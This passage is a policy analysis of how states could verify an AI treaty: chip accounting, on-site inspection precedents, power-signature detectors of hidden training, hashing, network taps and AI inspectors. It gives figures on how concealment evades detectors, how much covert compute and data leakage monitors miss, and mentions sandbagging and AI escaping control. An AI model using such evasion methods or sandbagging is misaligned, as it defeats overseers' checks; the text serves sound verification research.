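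**Seals and cameras.** A seal shows whether someone has opened a server, though it can't prevent them from doing so. More than 23,000 seals are in place at nuclear facilities, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would also install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to see whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. Inspectors could check the recordings on site, as Baker and colleagues suggest, so that no live pictures leave the building. Repairs complicate the inspectors' work. If 5 percent of the servers at a 100,000-chip site need work each year, technicians will break about twelve seals a week, and inspectors will have to watch each repair in person or on a recording.

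Physical accounting exposes fairly little sensitive information. A serial number reveals nothing about an AI model, and screens, documents and customers' names can stay out of sight. Cabling is harder to protect because its layout may reveal how a company links its chips. The owner could cover the network switches as long as inspectors can still count the servers. MIRI's draft would let sensitive facilities give inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checks, so the equipment running those checks would have to be more trustworthy.

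**Reporting.** At Votkinsk the inspectors recorded their measurements on forms that both governments had agreed on, and made two originals so that each side could keep one. A report on a data center would list the servers checked, the seals applied or broken, and any request that the host refused. The INF Treaty also set up a standing commission in Geneva to settle disputes over procedure.

### Thirteen years at a factory gate

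Frequent repairs and deliveries are a reason to keep inspectors on site continuously. The INF Treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants for up to 13 years. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an official American history published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains why. The Soviet Union planned to keep building a permitted missile, the SS-25, at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometers northeast of Moscow. The SS-25's first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20, so an SS-20 could have left the plant in an SS-25's canister.

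The American inspectors watched the plant's gates day and night, patrolled its 4.7-kilometer perimeter, and measured railcars big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant. Eight times a year, they could pick a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors kept a similar post at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile.

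The post took almost two years to work as intended. Installing the barriers, cameras and sensors took most of the first year, and the X-ray machine for scanning the railcars took longer. In March 1990 three railcars carrying missiles left without a scan because Soviet officials still objected to the machine's tape storage and safety procedures. The American secretary of state protested, and experts from both governments spent five days at the plant. The machine was running by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An AI agreement could avoid some of these problems if both sides tested the equipment before they signed.

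The treaty's inspections ended in 2001, but START I also covered the plant, and Arms Control Wonk's *Votkinsk Portal Monitoring Facility* (2009) found that Americans were apparently still there.

Monitoring the gates would suit data centers reasonably well, and Scher and Thiergart thought that states could jointly monitor the fences and entrances within two years. But inspectors would have to search more than they did at the missile plant in Magna. A banned missile needed a railcar or a very large truck, so the Soviet inspectors there had to measure only the largest of the 400 to 500 vehicles that passed through each week. A server fits in a van and a chip in a backpack, so inspectors at a data center would have to search almost everything that leaves. They would also miss a finished model sent out over a cable.

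Permanent presence also takes a lot of people. Four people were on duty at Votkinsk at all times, which is enough work for about 16 people at 42 hours a week each. The rest of the thirty were officers, interpreters, medical staff and cooks, though most of them also took shifts. Posts of that size at all 86 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue would need about 2,600 residents. Permanent presence makes more sense at a few of the largest sites, with cameras and visits for the others.

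### Six layers of checking

In a July 2025 working paper for RAND, Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims to check: the declared computations happened as described, they followed the rules, the declared sites did no other large-scale work, and no large site is hidden. A cheater will target the claim that is easiest to fake, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle support all four claims on its own.

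| Layer | What it could catch when others fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips, which sign records of what the chips ran | False accounts of a computation, even if all the staff keep quiet | Partial; chipmakers offer versions, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Undeclared work on chips whose own security somebody has broken | Needs new devices and ways to analyze the data |
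| Analog sensors, such as power meters, plus recomputation | Undeclared work that the taps miss or cannot read | Needs new methods, and perhaps millions of sensors |
| Whistleblower programs | Tampering with any of the devices, and hidden sites | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions among people who would never volunteer information | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Violations at places the host does not let inspectors visit | Exists |

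The chip layer would reveal the most, but also has the worst security problems. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, a feature that lets an outsider run an agreed test on a chip without seeing the data. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions and in the security hardware they rely on. If such flaws could not be fixed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

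Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, which seems truer of the technical layers than of the human ones. Whistleblowers, interviews and human spies can all fail if a government confines the cheating to a few loyal people and watches them closely. If each of the three had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, at least one would succeed 87.5 percent of the time if they were independent, but only 50 percent of the time if they always failed together. Large projects do involve many people (the paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors at OpenAI, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254), but Baker and colleagues expect the number to fall as AI takes over more of the engineering. Only the human layers are close to ready, so a treaty signed soon would in effect have closer to two layers than six.

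Baker and colleagues count cameras and searches for hidden rooms as supplements to the six layers, because a determined cheater could get around them or because they prove too little on their own. The layers still depend on these measures, since a network tap is useless if a technician can run another cable around it.

### Who does the inspecting

Each state could send its own inspectors, or the parties could use a new or existing institution. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed at Uppsala University, the choice varied with the number of parties. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time and an institution's inspectors 4.9 percent of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Part of the reason is that the number of pairs of states inspecting each other grows quickly as parties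 are added. Two states make one pair, ten make 45, and 190 make nearly 18,000.

Institutions also used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's permanently running cameras, eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues infer that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits as a backup. But the figures measure only how often treaties used these methods, not how well they worked. Nearly all the best-known bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so they may be a poor guide to how China would behave.

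If many parties are involved, they recommend creating a new organization modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has experience with private industry. They advise against giving the job to the IAEA, which already carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would more likely start with each side's own inspectors. Each government would trust its own inspectors and could use its own intelligence to direct them, but the host would have more reason to fear spying. Baker and colleagues think a host might trust a third party more, but a third party would take longer to set up and would know less. As a compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

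Mutual inspection also requires staff at home to escort foreign inspectors. By one official count, the On-Site Inspection Agency carried out 452 inspections under the INF Treaty, not counting its post at Votkinsk, and escorted 270 foreign teams.

### Pay and private owners

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior machine learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits staff to seven years, so it loses experienced people.

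The pay gap matters less for inspectors who count chips than for those who judge code. The 23 contractors at Votkinsk included civil engineers, electronics technicians, linguists and data specialists, and a data center team could have a similar mix. If a treaty needs AI experts, a hundred paid $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, about the price of 3,300 H100s. Governments could afford that, but they would have to pay some inspectors far more than their usual scales allow.

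Most American data centers belong to companies, which would not be parties to the treaty, but there are precedents for inspecting private sites. The plant at Magna belonged to Hercules, a private company, and kept operating while Soviet inspectors watched its gates. MIRI's draft cites American meat producers, who may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. Neither case is very close, because Hercules was a military supplier and meat inspectors work for the producers' own government. A cloud company would be admitting a rival power's officials to a building that holds its customers' work, and would probably want a law that requires it to admit them and protects it from customers' claims.

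### Evaluators inside the companies

American AI companies have begun to admit outsiders without a law requiring it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

In October, Anthropic began giving six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can black out a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified. METR says it takes no payment for its evaluation work. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and is paying for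 its work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

OpenAI's version is narrower. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They may see some of the material OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual property grounds, and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones' parent organization is suing OpenAI, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the program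 much more restrictive than Altman's pledge.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, show how an inspected party can limit interviews. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and treaty inspectors would need at least that right.

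Chinese regulators have legal powers to inspect training data and algorithms and to require security assessments before a public release, the analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Chinese rules also do not provide for independent evaluators to stay inside a company during training.

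A Chinese company cannot refuse its regulator. METR needs Anthropic's permission to work there, but it sees development as it happens. Neither arrangement would do much to reassure the other government, because Beijing has no reason to treat an American nonprofit as neutral, and Chinese regulators answer to the state that a treaty would be checking. Neither arrangement is meant to count chips, either. Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms could still help negotiators, because they are working examples of what a company will show outsiders, what it insists on hiding, and how outsiders can report that it hid something.

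## Finding out what a training run is for

Counting the chips in a data center does not show what they are computing. To learn what a rival's training run is for, a government would have to establish four things, each harder than the one before: that the site is training a model instead of answering users' requests, that the run is no larger than its owner declared, that the owner is using the declared code and data, and that the run's purpose is acceptable. In 2026 researchers tested or designed tools for the first three, working mostly with single chips or simulations, but nobody has a tool that measures purpose.

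### Training or answering requests

Training and inference run on the same chips but load them differently. In each step of a training run, the chips process some data and update the model's weights. In a large run, thousands of chips do this together and draw less power while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Users' requests arrive irregularly, so power use at a site that only answers them should have no steady rhythm.

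Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data center's power supply could pick up this rhythm. Measurements from real facilities are proprietary, so they simulated a data center. One large job used 90 percent of the computing power, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference.

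The rhythm of a real run drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, which defeats a test for one fixed frequency. The researchers adapted a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each frequency stands out in each frame. It then picks one frequency per frame so as to maximize

V = (total prominence − λ × total change in frequency) / number of frames

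Prominence is the logarithm of a frequency's strength relative to the typical level in its frame, and λ is a penalty for jumping between frequencies. A slowly drifting rhythm scores high, while random fluctuations score low because their strongest frequency keeps jumping.

The researchers set the threshold so that 1 percent of five-minute windows without a large training run would cause a false alarm. At that setting, the detector caught every unconcealed run when the rhythm was steady and 96 percent when it drifted the most. A fixed-frequency test caught 98 percent of the steady runs but only 59 percent of those that drifted slightly. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to 33 percent with only one.

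The researchers then tried eight concealment strategies at 46 settings, and in 43 of those settings the detector still caught at least 95 percent of windows. The most effective variant they found hid 73 percent of windows. But a frontier run lasts for weeks, so inspectors can combine evidence from many windows. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run, the method caught 44 percent of these runs within an hour and 87 percent within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13 percent would have escaped this test however long the monitoring lasted.

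Concealment also made training less efficient. In a trial with a very small language model, the most effective variant needed 93 percent more compute to reach the same quality, and another strategy needed 267 percent more. If the lower figure held at full scale, a 30-day run would take about 58 days on the same chips, giving a rival's intelligence services four more weeks to find it by other means.

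Combining windows also keeps false alarms manageable. A false alarm rate of 1 percent per window would produce about three alarms a day at every innocent site. At 0.1 percent per run, inspectors watching all 86 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue would have about an 8 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one of them, if real sites behave like the simulated site.

That is a large assumption, because Kimpson and colleagues built the inference half of the simulation themselves and could not check it against real recordings. The training half rests on published measurements. The detector also responds to a rhythm that some harmless work shares, such as processing requests in large batches, and it covers only training in which the chips work in step. Some sites may install equipment that smooths their power use to help the grid, and the meter there would have to sit between that equipment and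 the chips. The researchers plan a test with many real chips but do not yet have the hardware.

Other studies have used real hardware, one chip at a time. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. The software needed only a fraction of the detail the probe recorded, so inspectors could use simpler equipment.

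They also disguised training as inference in four ways, which reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent. When the software had not learned from a given disguise, it caught at least 99 percent of cases for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 percent. The researchers designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so a new disguise might be harder to catch.

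Reading the chips' counters would be cheaper than fitting probes. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), Rahman and Tajdari used only measurements that Nvidia chips already provide. Gargiulo and Kulp report that the method averaged 98.2 percent accuracy across twenty families of disguise but 42.6 percent on the hardest family. The chips' owner could falsify the counters. Inspectors could avoid that problem by using their own probes, but they would need access to the hardware.

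### Checking against the declared work

All these detectors test whether a chip is training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested instead whether a chip is doing anything its owner has not declared. He recorded the current drawn by one H200 while it answered requests or sat idle, the two permitted activities, and had software flag anything that looked different. The software needed no examples of training.

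The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a day-long test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted requests, the shortest lasting about five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time.

That false alarm rate is still far too high for a large site. If each of 100,000 chips had its own probe and set off one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to monitor a sample of chips, or wait for alarms to repeat. Kimpson also used one small model with 168 million weights. A real provider may serve many large models at once, and inspectors would need to record each one.

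The check depends on that reference recording. When Kimpson left a declared type of work out of it entirely, the alarm was on almost the whole time the chip did that work, so inspectors would at least notice. Other faults in the recording were worse, and in one case the software missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording, spread it over several days, and regularly test the detector with work they know to be training. Inspectors who compare nuclear warheads with a template similarly have to know first that the template came from a real warhead.

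### Whether the run is larger than declared

A site with permission to train may still be doing more than it declared. Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. A power meter outside the chip can't measure any of these, so its readings don't put a reliable upper limit on the number of operations.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, calculated how much this matters. They define β as the largest amount of undeclared computing that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period at full speed. If energy were the only limit, then

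β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔE / (r_hidden × C)

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy use per declared operation. r_hidden is the lowest energy use per undeclared operation. ΔE is the uncertainty about energy used for everything else, such as cooling, and C is the machine's total capacity in operations. Undeclared work must also fit into the remaining machine time, so the real β is the smaller of the energy limit and the time limit.

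Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity, each declared operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy, and each undeclared operation uses 1 unit. The first term is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 1 = 0.25, so a quarter of the capacity could be in secret use before counting the uncertainty about cooling.

Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a β of 1.16 in the worst case. β can exceed 1 because chips perform more operations per second in less precise number formats. The researchers also found that a cheating owner could hide enough work to reach a β of at least 0.41. With extra restrictions, including the inspectors' right to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, they reduced β to 0.059.

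The table applies these figures to the site with 100,000 H100s discussed earlier, on the assumption that they carry over from the older A100.

| Evidence | β | Time for undeclared work to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time for it to match Grok 4's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power meter alone, worst case | 1.16 | About 2.4 hours | About 50 days |
| Power meter alone, amount shown to be possible | 0.41 | About 7 hours | About 4.6 months |
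| Power meter, repeated work and other restrictions | 0.059 | About 2 days | About 2.7 years |

A power meter alone isn't enough for either a strict ceiling or early warning of a frontier run. Combined with the restrictions, it would give a rival plenty of warning, but within two days an owner could still exceed MIRI's proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. The figures assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place, which a meter can't confirm. They probably overstate the danger in the worst case, though, because the least precise number formats are less useful for training.

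### Checking the code and data

Inspectors could confirm that the declared work took place by recomputation, in which trusted machines repeat a sample of it. The owner would first record a hash of the code, the data, and the model's weights at regular intervals, and give the inspectors only the hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The inspectors would later choose intervals at random, and the owner would have to give the matching files to a trusted facility, which would repeat the calculation and compare the results.

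A mismatch does not always mean cheating, because chips round numbers and the same calculation can end slightly differently if they add the numbers in another order. Inspectors then have to tolerate small differences, which leaves room to hide things. Recent work on inference has obtained identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests were the same, so owners may have to log those details too.

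In the Oxford report on verification, Harack and colleagues propose giving this job to the neutral data center that both governments had checked in advance. The center would check each file against its hash and then run tests on it, and the inspectors could keep some of the tests secret from the owner. Only the results would leave the building. Human inspectors would make sure that equipment at the owner's site matched the design and that nobody tampered with it.

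The AI chips could produce the hashes. A chip with Confidential Computing can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running. Existing versions have known flaws. New features would take several years to reach enough chips and might need help from Nvidia and Huawei. Rivals would also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

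Hashes could also come from separate devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install these within months. The devices would not need the most advanced chips, so the two governments could oversee their manufacture. Inspectors could use both sources at once, so a cheater would have to defeat two unrelated systems. Harack and colleagues estimate that such a scheme could work within a few years. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers can split training among small sites with little penalty.

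*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design for the network version. Devices on every cable into and out of a cluster would hash all the traffic, and the owner would store the traffic itself. Inspectors could pick any hash and ask the owner to send the matching data to a trusted facility. If the owner had falsified 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one.

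Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber without any electronics, would let the owner confirm that inspectors receive only hashes and let inspectors confirm that the owner had not altered the hashes on the way. Both sides would contribute to any random numbers the device used.

The device is meant to stop the results of secret work from getting out, so it would not prevent the work. Some data could also leave disguised as ordinary traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak up to about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in under three days. They expect exactly repeatable inference to reduce this leakage considerably. They have not tested the design in hardware, and estimate that a demonstration would cost roughly a few months' pay for a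 small engineering team.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways for data to leave a guarded site without using the monitored cables. It finds that inspectors could probably limit these leaks to a few kilobits a second for less than 1 percent of the cluster's cost, though that estimate comes from three weeks of reading. Even if the estimate is right, the leak that Cankaya and colleagues expect within permitted traffic is thousands of times larger, so the monitored cables look like the bigger problem.

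If the devices caught nearly all the traffic, MIRI expects inspectors could confirm that a site runs only approved models, that it hosts no unreported training, and that safety tests used the real model rather than a substitute.

Inspectors can already check, in some conditions, that a provider is running the declared model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to every intermediate value in a calculation. The checker then picks a random path from the output back to the input and recalculates each value along it. A full mathematical proof takes about 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model, while producing a sampled proof takes milliseconds.

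The method was tested on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, an older language model. It detected models that behaved very differently from the declared one, but a slightly altered model might pass. It covers only inference. It also shows the checker some of the model's internal values, so a rival government could use it only inside something like the Oxford report's neutral facility.

### The first pilots

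Engineers have begun to build parts of these schemes. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is testing recomputation with network taps on one rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat the equipment. Lucid's pilot is the more convincing of the two because that team controls the test plan and will publish failures as well as successes. The article gives no results for either project, and both companies have an interest in the field's success.

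A pilot on one rack can show whether the hashes match and whether the tests slow the chips down, but not whether inspectors at a site with 100,000 chips could keep thousands of racks sealed and tapped while technicians replace parts every day. The three example claims in Amodo's article also don't cover what a training run is for. They are that certain chips do only inference, that a particular model passed agreed tests before the company used it for AI research, and that training follows agreed code and data.

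### Why the purpose is out of reach

Even if inspectors confirmed the kind of work, its size, the code and the data, they might not know what the run was for, because a general model has both civilian and military uses. The same run could produce a tutor, a research assistant for drug companies and a tool for finding flaws in a rival's software. The developer trains the model on a broad mix of text and code, and customers decide most of its uses afterwards.

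Some runs do have a fairly obvious purpose. If a model were trained only on radar recordings of foreign aircraft, inspectors who had checked the data would recognize a military project. But the standoff is about superintelligence, which would almost certainly be general, so this exception helps least with the projects that matter most.

Intent also leaves no physical trace, since chips draw the same current whatever their owner plans to do with the model. In one of Kimpson's experiments, a run carried out the steps of training but discarded every update, so it produced no improved model. His software flagged it just as it flagged real training.

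Inspectors could find useful evidence of intent in budgets, contracts and emails, and by interviewing staff. But even an honest engineer can report only what the company intends now. The weights will still exist after a change of management or government, and a state could order a company to hand over a model it had trained for shopping advice. Evidence of harmless intent is therefore much less reassuring than evidence that a dangerous model doesn't exist.

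The remaining difficulty is that "destabilizing" has no agreed definition. It could mean a project whose owner intends to dominate other states, one that would make domination possible whatever the owner intends, or one that would put its owner too far ahead for rivals to respond in time.

Whether a run counts as destabilizing depends on which of these meanings is used. Suppose the leading state and a state two years behind it each start a run of 5 × 10²⁷ operations, ten times the size of Grok 4's, and both say it is for commercial products. If intent is what matters and both are telling the truth, neither run is destabilizing. If the model's abilities matter, both may be. If the size of the lead matters, the leader's run is destabilizing and the follower's is probably stabilizing, because it narrows the gap. A leading state would be very unlikely to sign an agreement based on this last meaning,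 since it would restrict only that state's runs.

The reasoning behind MAIM fits the second meaning best, because a system that escapes its owner's control threatens rivals whatever the owner intended. On that meaning, inspectors need to know only whether a run would produce a system with dangerous abilities, not what the run is for. That is still hard to determine, but they can at least look for evidence.

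### What inspectors could check instead

Inspectors could use several proxies for a dangerous project, and each makes mistakes in both directions.

| Proxy | What inspectors would check | Dangerous project it could miss | Harmless project it could flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run size | Operations in one training run | Further training of a strong existing model | A large commercial model no better than its rivals |
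| Automated AI research | Which models design and run experiments, and what people still decide | A research project led by people that gets the same result | Ordinary use of AI tools for writing software |
| Tested abilities | Scores on agreed tests | A model that performs below its real ability | A model that finds software flaws so that defenders can fix them |

The size of a training run is the easiest indicator to measure but the least informative about danger, so it would work better as a trigger for closer inspection than as the basis for a final judgment.

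Automated AI research is closer to what MAIM's supporters fear, since an intelligence recursion consists of it. Network records might show which model a company uses for its research, as one of Amodo's example claims requires, but they would reveal much less about how far people still direct the work. Finding that out would take interviews or access to internal records, and neither would remove Abecassis's objection that developers can approach the line in small steps.

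Tests of a model's abilities are the most direct evidence of what a training run is for. In the neutral facility, inspectors could run secret tests on a model without obtaining its weights. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could, among the unsolved problems. A test of the finished model also comes too late to give warning, so the agreement would have to require tests at intervals during training and include a rule for what happens when a score passes the line.

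The three proxies would cover some of each other's gaps if used together. A large run, or a company handing its research to AI systems, could lead to tests during training, and governments would then judge the run by its test scores. They would still have to agree on the tests, and a state ahead in some ability would have a reason to leave that ability out of them.

### Accounting for compute as inspectors do for plutonium

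Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades without verifying intent. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, inspectors aim to detect in time any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons "or for purposes unknown". The agency counts eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb. If that much is missing and the government can't account for it, the inspectors do not have to prove that it went into a bomb.

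An AI agreement could use the same approach. Owners would declare what their chips did and let inspectors check the declarations. Any large amount of unexplained computing would be a problem, whatever it was for. Kimpson suggests treating an alarm from his software as the IAEA treats an anomaly, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. The owner may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

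The accounts would not be very precise. With the best β that Kimpson and colleagues obtained, the operator of the site with 100,000 chips could hide about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is 46 times MIRI's proposed ceiling, but only about 9 percent of Grok 4's training run. Large plants that separate plutonium have a similar problem. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are off by 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing unnoticed, enough for ten bombs. The IAEA adds cameras, seals and resident inspectors at such plants because the accounts are not enough, and an AI agreement would need similar measures.

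More importantly, the comparison fails because the declared product of a training run is the model, which may be what rivals fear. A state that wants a bomb has to divert material from a nuclear power station's declared activity of generating electricity, but a data center's owner could account for every operation and still build a destabilizing system. A finished model is also easy to copy, so inspectors who know where the original is cannot be sure there are no copies elsewhere.

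So checking for diversion would work fairly well against secret work at declared sites, but would do little about a dangerous project that the owner had openly declared. For that, states would also need the proxies, written into the agreement as a list of activities and test results that require notice or a pause. The IAEA's experience with Iran suggests that inspectors can take years to judge purpose without such a list. The agency reported in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a bomb before the end of 2003. A similar delay would make a finding too late to help with an AI project that takes months. An AI inspector could not shorten the delay much, because it too would need governments to define what counts as destabilizing.

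## Using AI systems as inspectors

A government can't tell whether a rival's code and test results cross an agreed line unless someone reads them. Scher and Thiergart observe that more physical access can often make up for verification tools that do not exist yet. That works for counting chips, but a rival would refuse to let foreign engineers read its code.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that an AI system review material on site and issue either a short report that leaves out confidential material or a simple verdict on compliance. Ideally, the other government would learn only whether the facility was creating new destabilizing models. They prefer an AI system because human inspectors might pick up or leak secrets by accident. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible" and give it one paragraph, so most of the detail has to come from nuclear arms control and recent computer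 science.

### The warhead precedent

Past treaties mostly counted missiles and bombers, partly because nobody had a good way to confirm that an object was a real warhead without exposing its design. The host fears that inspectors will learn how the weapon works, while the inspectors fear that the host will show them a dummy and keep the warhead.

Weapons laboratories developed the information barrier to let inspectors check warheads without learning secret design details. It takes a revealing measurement, such as the radiation from a warhead, and shows the inspectors only an agreed result, often just pass or fail. The attribute method checks whether the object has certain properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The template method compares the object with one that the inspectors already accept as genuine.

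*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that a list of attributes may contain secrets, because it has to describe real warheads closely enough to exclude fakes. A template is useless if it was made from a dummy, so *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests making it from a warhead taken at random from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, since a state is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on.

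Either way, the host must now be sure that the barrier does not leak information, and the inspectors must be sure that no hidden function in it falsifies the result. Verifying this is extremely difficult, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), because the electronics may contain millions of components too small for X-rays to show.

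Researchers built a barrier with no programmable parts, using about 500 resistors, transistors and similar components, each about a centimeter in size. It fires neutrons at an object and counts those that arrive within two agreed time windows. Arrival time depends on a neutron's energy, and different kinds of uranium absorb neutrons of different energies. In a test, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium, which stood in for a warhead, from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The raw signal reached only 15 components. The researchers have not yet worked out how to certify the parts or how to check the rest of the equipment, including the detector.

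An AI inspector would be far harder to check. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors, or 160 million for every part in that barrier. Even a small language model has billions of weights that nobody can interpret one by one.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a way to verify a warhead without measuring its secret design. The method borrows from cryptography the idea of proving a claim while revealing nothing else. For example, if a genuine warhead would add 400 bubbles to a particular neutron detector, the host secretly loads that detector with 600 bubbles beforehand, and the inspectors check only that the total is about 1,000. A genuine warhead brings every detector to the same total, so the totals reveal nothing about its shape.

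Software has a partial equivalent in hashes, but a hash cannot show whether new code breaks a rule. Checking that requires reading the code.

### China's neural network

Chinese researchers have already proposed an AI inspector for warheads. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids using a template, which might be false or might leak. The researchers simulated neutrons passing through real and fake warheads, then through a plastic plate with 400 holes that the host fills according to a secret pattern. The plate scrambles the image of the warhead. They trained a neural network to sort the scrambled readings into real and fake.

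Under their plan, the two governments would jointly run the simulations, train the network and seal it. The researchers have not tried it on a real warhead. According to The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, they still have to convince the Chinese military that the system will not leak information and persuade other countries, especially the United States, to accept it.

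The network classifies loose pieces of uranium as a real warhead if their mass and enrichment match those of one. Its designers wanted this because it shows that the network ignores the weapon's design, but it also prevents inspectors from telling a warhead from a pile of the same uranium. AI inspection of data centers would involve a similar tradeoff, since the inspector cannot check any detail that the host withholds.

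### From agreement to erasure

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of an AI model as a neutral intermediary. Parties who distrust each other give private data to a model they all accept, and they get back only the answer. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to protect its trade secrets. They agree on a model and a fixed question. The model reads the company's code, and the system releases only "YES" or "NO".

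Two governments would have to agree on the same things, and on which records the model may read. "Is this project destabilizing?" would be a poor question until someone defines "destabilizing." A better question would be about something that records can show, such as whether any training run since the last inspection exceeded its declared size, or whether AI systems launched experiments that no employee had approved.

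Each side must then confirm that the agreed model is the one running. Duddu and He (2026) built what they describe as the first working system of this kind in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. The model runs in a protected part of the hardware, which issues an attestation with signed hashes of the weights, the input and the answer. The attestation also covers a random number the checker has just chosen, so the operator cannot reuse an old attestation.

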